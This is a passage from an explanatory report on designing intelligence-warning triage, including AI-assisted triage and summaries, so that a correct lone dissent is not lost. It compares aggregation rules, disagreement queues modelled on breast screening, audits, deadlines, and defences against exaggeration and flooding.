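Seeing one dissenter made people better at resisting a wrong majority but worse at following a right one. When five advisers split three to two, their advice did not improve accuracy on any task, which Tsuchiya and Baba attribute to confusion. Showing a lone dissenter is a good choice if the reader only has to decide whether to order a check that takes few resources, but less attractive if the reader has to decide at once who is right.

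The best way to present a split panel is still an open question. Sasahara and colleagues propose, but did not run, a comparison of three displays: every individual verdict, the verdicts with the vote margin and an estimate of confidence, or one combined answer with the full panel available on request. Each display would include an explanation of how much disagreement is normal in a good panel.

A triage program can also predict how particular people would label a report, instead of predicting only the majority's label. Munir and colleagues describe "jury learning", in which the user chooses whose predicted votes to count. An officer could ask how counterterrorism specialists would probably rate a message that contains a bomb-maker's nickname. The program needs many past labels from each person, and an officer can pick jurors who will give the answer he or she wants. The mixed results described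 earlier, on hate speech and sexism, don't yet show that modelling individual annotators protects a correct minority.

### Choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose choosing the answer that is more popular than people predict. Each person answers the question and estimates how others will answer. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outnumbered. "No" therefore gets more votes than the group predicted, and the method selects it.

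Suppose that ten analysts vote on whether a message is a threat. Three recognise a nickname and vote yes, but they know that few colleagues would recognise it, so they predict that 25% of the group will vote yes. The other seven vote no and predict 5%. The average prediction is

$$\frac{3\times25\%+7\times5\%}{10}=11\%$$

The actual share is 30%, so "yes" is surprisingly popular and wins with three votes out of ten.

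Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. The art questions are the closest to rare threats, because expensive works are rare and respondents allow for that. The average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from half to about a quarter.

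The "surprisingly popular" method has weaker results for future events. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, compared it with a majority vote on sports and elections. Among people who had done well on a quiz about American politics, it predicted 82.7% of the 2018 races correctly, against 79.6% for the majority vote. Among people who described themselves as extremely knowledgeable, it did worse than the majority vote, at 71.8% against 77.3%. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, had better results with a related method for combining probabilities, which beat the existing approaches they tried on 500 yes-or-no problems.

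In a small office, the method doesn't separate correct lone warnings from mistaken ones. Analysts who know that flags are rare will predict that about 1% of their colleagues will flag any given message. One flag among ten people is 10%, so every lone flag becomes surprisingly popular. An analyst could also cheat by predicting that nobody will agree with her, which makes her own vote more surprising. Prelec and colleagues suggest rewarding accurate predictions to discourage this. Asking for predictions may still be worthwhile, because someone who flags a message and expects nine colleagues to disagree probably thinks she knows something they don't, and a supervisor can ask what it is.

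### How many flags should it take?

Take the ten independent analysts from the earlier false-alarm example, who each flag 30% of real threats and 1% of harmless reports, and suppose that 10,000 harmless reports arrive every day. Nobody can read that many, so imagine that software has learned each analyst's rules, as TIDE does, and applies them to the reports. The chance that a report gets at least *m* flags is

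$$\sum_{j=m}^{10}\binom{10}{j}f^{\,j}(1-f)^{10-j}$$

with *f* equal to 0.30 for a real threat and 0.01 for a harmless report. The last column assumes that a first look at a false alarm takes 15 minutes and that people work eight hours a day.

| Flags needed | Real threats caught | False alarms a day | Staff needed for the false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 97% | 956 | 30 people |
| Two | 85% | 43 | One or two people |
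| Three | 62% | 1 | A few minutes' work |
| Six, a majority | 5% | Almost none | Almost none |

Requiring two flags is again the best rule, this time because of staffing. Requiring only one would take 28 more people, who might catch more threats on other work.

Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, explain why the majority does so badly. If *q* is the share of the group that must raise a flag, a large group can reduce misses and false alarms together only when

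$$\text{false-alarm rate}<q<\text{hit rate}$$

Here *q* must be between 1% and 30%, which means one or two flags out of ten. A majority rule is outside that range whenever each analyst catches fewer than half of the real threats.

Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, tested adjustable thresholds on readings of 182 mammograms by 101 radiologists. The average radiologist caught 76% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 34% of the healthy women. The researchers simulated groups of five and tuned the threshold on half the mammograms. On the other half, the groups caught 86% of cancers with about the same false alarm rate as the average radiologist. With a higher threshold, the groups could instead cut false alarms to 23% while catching about as many cancers as the average radiologist. Tuning requires cases with known answers, which are scarce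 for terrorist plots.

The table overstates performance when analysts make the same errors. In an extreme case, the ten analysts work in two offices of five, and everyone in an office relies on the same source and gives the same answer. Every flag then comes with four others, so the one-flag and two-flag rules both catch 51% of threats and produce 199 false alarms a day. The one-flag rule misses far more threats than it would with ten independent analysts, and the two-flag rule produces nearly five times as many false alarms. Requiring a flag from each office would cut the false alarms to one a day but catch only 9% of threats. Most real groups will fall between this extreme and full independence.

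A one-flag rule makes most sense for evidence that only one analyst has seen, because no colleague can supply the second flag. If 500 of the 10,000 harmless reports contain such evidence, escalating them on one flag produces five false alarms a day. The rule catches 30% of the real threats of this kind, while a two-flag rule would catch none. The other 9,500 reports, which still need two flags, add about 41 false alarms, for a total of 46 a day, which two people could handle. A colleague can then examine the evidence and give her opinion, but her agreement shouldn't be required, because requiring it would reduce the share of these threats caught from 30% to 9%.

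### A separate queue for disagreements

Breast screening offers the best evidence on sending disagreements to a separate queue. In Norway, two radiologists independently score every mammogram, and if either sees anything suspicious, radiologists discuss the case and decide by consensus whether to call the woman back. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women through this system. Of the 3,024 cancers that screening found, 697 (23%) had been flagged by only one radiologist. A rule that required both to agree would have missed those 697 cancers at that screening.

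Radiologists discussed 35,818 lone flags to find those 697 cancers, or about 51 flags for each cancer. They cleared three quarters of the women without further tests, so the main burden was the radiologists' time. *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) reports 815 disagreements over two years at one British screening unit, which led to 312 recalls and the detection of 40 cancers.

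*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports the effect of adding a second radiologist who couldn't see the first one's verdict. Among 99,013 screenings, the second reader raised the number of cancers found from 616 to 698 and the number of false alarms from 2,312 to 2,842, which is between six and seven extra false alarms for each extra cancer. The comparison with intelligence work is limited, because radiologists look at the same images and a biopsy can settle most disputes, while intelligence officers will often check a warning and still not know whether it is right.

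An agency would also have to decide which disagreements belong in the queue. If five analysts say 30% and five say 70%, they disagree a lot, but the average already justifies a check. The queue should hold reports whose combined score is below the threshold and whose highest individual estimate is above it. If there are too many reports, officers could start with those for which the worried analyst has named a quick test.

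Such a queue leaves out anything that everyone overlooked. In the Norwegian study, 911 women were diagnosed with cancer between screenings, and both radiologists had judged the mammograms of 735 of them normal. Some of those tumours probably weren't visible yet, but in earlier reviews, reviewers who knew about the later diagnosis found signs of 20–25% of such cancers on the previous mammogram.

### Let weak warnings add up

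A warning that doesn't justify a check today can still matter if another arrives next month. In the Norwegian study, women whom the consensus discussion had cleared had 2.4 times the odds of a cancer before their next screening, and 2.8 times the odds of a cancer found at that screening, compared with women whom both radiologists had passed immediately. Clearing a case lowers the suspicion without removing it, which is a reason to keep the record open.

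Software can keep a running total for each phone number, person or place. Suppose that a certain kind of suspicious contact occurs in 20% of weeks when a phone belongs to a plotter and 5% of weeks when it doesn't. Each week with such a contact multiplies the odds of a plot by 4, and each quiet week multiplies them by

$$\frac{0.80}{0.95}\approx0.84$$

If the probability starts at 1 in 1,000, two suspicious weeks in a row raise it to 1.6% and a third raises it to 6%, well above the 2% threshold for a check. Ten quiet weeks then lower it to about 1.1%.

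The program has to count quiet weeks as well as suspicious ones. If it counted only suspicious weeks and escalated a phone after three of them, it would escalate nearly half of all innocent phones within a year. It also has to recognise repeats, because three reports from the same informant about the same conversation are one piece of evidence. Factories have used running totals of this kind to detect faults since the 1950s, but no public study tests them on intelligence warnings. One drawback is that innocent people could stay under suspicion for years because of coincidences, so the records need an expiry date.

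### Cases the model is unsure of, and reports it discards

A triage program can pass a report to a person when its confidence is low. Kohli describes one such system, Trust-or-Escalate, which relies on a single model's confidence and has mathematical guarantees on its reliability. These guarantees are useful for routine work, but a new kind of threat may look unlike anything they were based on.

Disagreement between several models is another possible trigger for human review, but Kohli's results show two problems with it. In one test, the nine models gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong. A rule that referred only split votes would have kept all 29 from reviewers. It would also have referred the other 681 questions, leaving reviewers with a lot of work. Ordinary reports would probably cause fewer splits, because Kohli deliberately included many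 questions that people dispute. The test also counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, so it can't show how the models would treat a correct human minority.

Only an audit, in which someone reads a random sample of the rejected reports, preferably without seeing their scores, can find threats that the software discards with confidence. If ten threats arrive each day among the 10,000 harmless reports and the office requires two flags, it misses between one and two threats a day. An auditor who reads 100 random discards a day will find a missed threat about once every two months. If all 100 had one flag, she will find one about every eight days.

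She should also read some discarded reports that have no flags. Those contain the threats that nobody wrote a rule to catch, and a program trained only on flagged reports would never learn to recognise them. But her audit could find no threats even when some had been discarded. If 1% of all discarded reports were real threats, a random sample of 300 would contain none about 5% of the time.

The Norwegian cancer registry did something close to an audit when it followed up the women whom radiologists had cleared. An intelligence agency has no registry that eventually shows whether each report was true, and the public record contains no trial of random audits in warning work. An agency could partly make up for the missing registry by planting invented threats among the real reports and counting how many reach a person, as long as it removed them before anyone acted on them.

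### A name, a deadline and the dissenter's own words

A warning can reach the right office and still go unanswered. One proposal is to assign each escalated warning to a named person who must answer by a deadline. Accreditation rules have long required American hospitals to do something similar with dangerous test results, by specifying who reports such a result, to whom, and how quickly.

The deadline for answering a warning should depend on its urgency. A warning of an attack within days should be answered within hours. If nobody answers in time, the software should send the warning to the next person up. Too many warnings would lead to form-letter answers, as with replies to diplomats' dissent messages. At 20 minutes per answer, 43 false alarms a day would take about 14 hours of work, and 956 would take about 319 hours.

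Nobody has publicly tested whether such deadlines improve decisions about warnings. Getting a reply did not help V., so a manager should also check a sample of the replies to see whether they address the evidence.

The summary must then preserve the dissent, and the safest way to ensure this is to bypass the language model. The software would copy the dissenter's own sentence, her estimate and the check she proposes into a fixed place in the finished text, and only a named editor could remove them. The position of the machine-written summary also matters. *First Impressions* (2026), which tested product reviews, found that an AI summary swayed readers' ratings more when it came before the users' reviews than when it came after them. The users' own reviews had the same influence in either position. This suggests printing the dissenter's words above the machine's summary, though choosing a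 product is very different from judging a threat.

A dissent box on every report would soon become as routine as a standing devil's advocate. An agency could limit the box to disagreements that would change what the reader does, such as when one analyst's estimate is above the threshold for a check and the group's is below it.

### How people would game these rules

Any rule that gives special attention to the highest estimate rewards exaggeration. An analyst who privately thinks there is a 5% chance of an attack may write 40% so that her warning appears on the official's screen. Scoring her forecasts discourages this, since her average Brier score would worsen from 0.05 to 0.17. But a useful record on rare threats takes years to build, and she may care more about being noticed this week.

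Fear of blame is probably a stronger motive. Suppose that a false alarm costs an analyst *f* in embarrassment and a missed attack costs her *m*. She protects herself by raising a flag whenever her probability is above

$$\frac{f}{f+m}$$

If a miss would hurt an analyst 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, she will flag any report with more than about a 0.1% chance of being a real threat, which is almost any report. If one of the ten analysts flags everything, the two-flag rule requires only one more flag from the other nine, and false alarms rise from 43 to 865 a day. If instead all ten become slightly more nervous and flag 5% of harmless reports without spotting more threats, false alarms rise to 861 a day.

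One remedy for too many flags is to limit each analyst to five urgent reports a week, so that she has to choose the ones she takes most seriously. In a bad week a sixth report might contain the real warning, so flags beyond the limit should still count in the ordinary way. Managers can also show each analyst her own false-alarm rate privately and, after a miss, make clear that they will ask whether her judgment was reasonable on the evidence she had. Punishing false alarms harshly would reduce the number of flags by silencing people like the tenth analyst.

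Adversaries can exploit the same rules. Suppose a hostile group produces 1,000 fake messages a day that look as alarming as real threats, and about 850 of them get two flags. An office that can check 100 reports a day could previously check all 43 false alarms and the eight or nine real threats. With the fake messages added, it receives about 900 reports a day, so it can check only one in nine and finds about one real threat a day.

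Grouping reports by origin partly defends against flooding, because hundreds of messages from one network can then count as a single case. Capping the share of the queue one origin can fill also helps, but it stops helping if the adversary hides its real message among the fakes from that origin, so officers should keep some capacity for random picks from the overflow. Keeping the exact thresholds secret makes flooding harder to aim, but it also makes a badly set threshold harder for outsiders and many of the agency's own analysts to detect.

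The table matches each choice to the stage at which dissent is lost.

| Design choice | Stage where dissent is lost | Tested or proposed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record and keep first judgments | The analyst lowers her own estimate | Tested in experiments | Less help from advice that is right |
| Record sources and reasons, and group shared sources | Aggregation | Proposed | Secrecy and analysts' time |
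| Show the spread and the highest estimate | Aggregation | Tested with AI advisers | People also resist correct majorities |
| Predict each rater's answer | Training on majority labels | Tested, with mixed results | The choice of raters can decide the answer |
| "Surprisingly popular" voting | Aggregation | Tested; weaker on future events | Escalates every lone flag in a small group |
| Separate queue for disagreements | Triage and escalation | In routine use in breast screening | About 51 reviews per cancer in Norway |
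| Running totals of weak warnings | Escalation | Used in factories; proposed for warnings | Lasting suspicion of innocent people |
| Refer cases the model is unsure of | Triage | Tested on language models | Confident mistakes get through |
| Audit random discards | Triage | Proposed | Many hours for each threat found |
| Named person and deadline | Decision | Proposed for warnings | Empty replies when there are too many |
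| Dissenter's own words in the summary | Summary | Proposed; order tested on product reviews | Becomes routine if every report has it |
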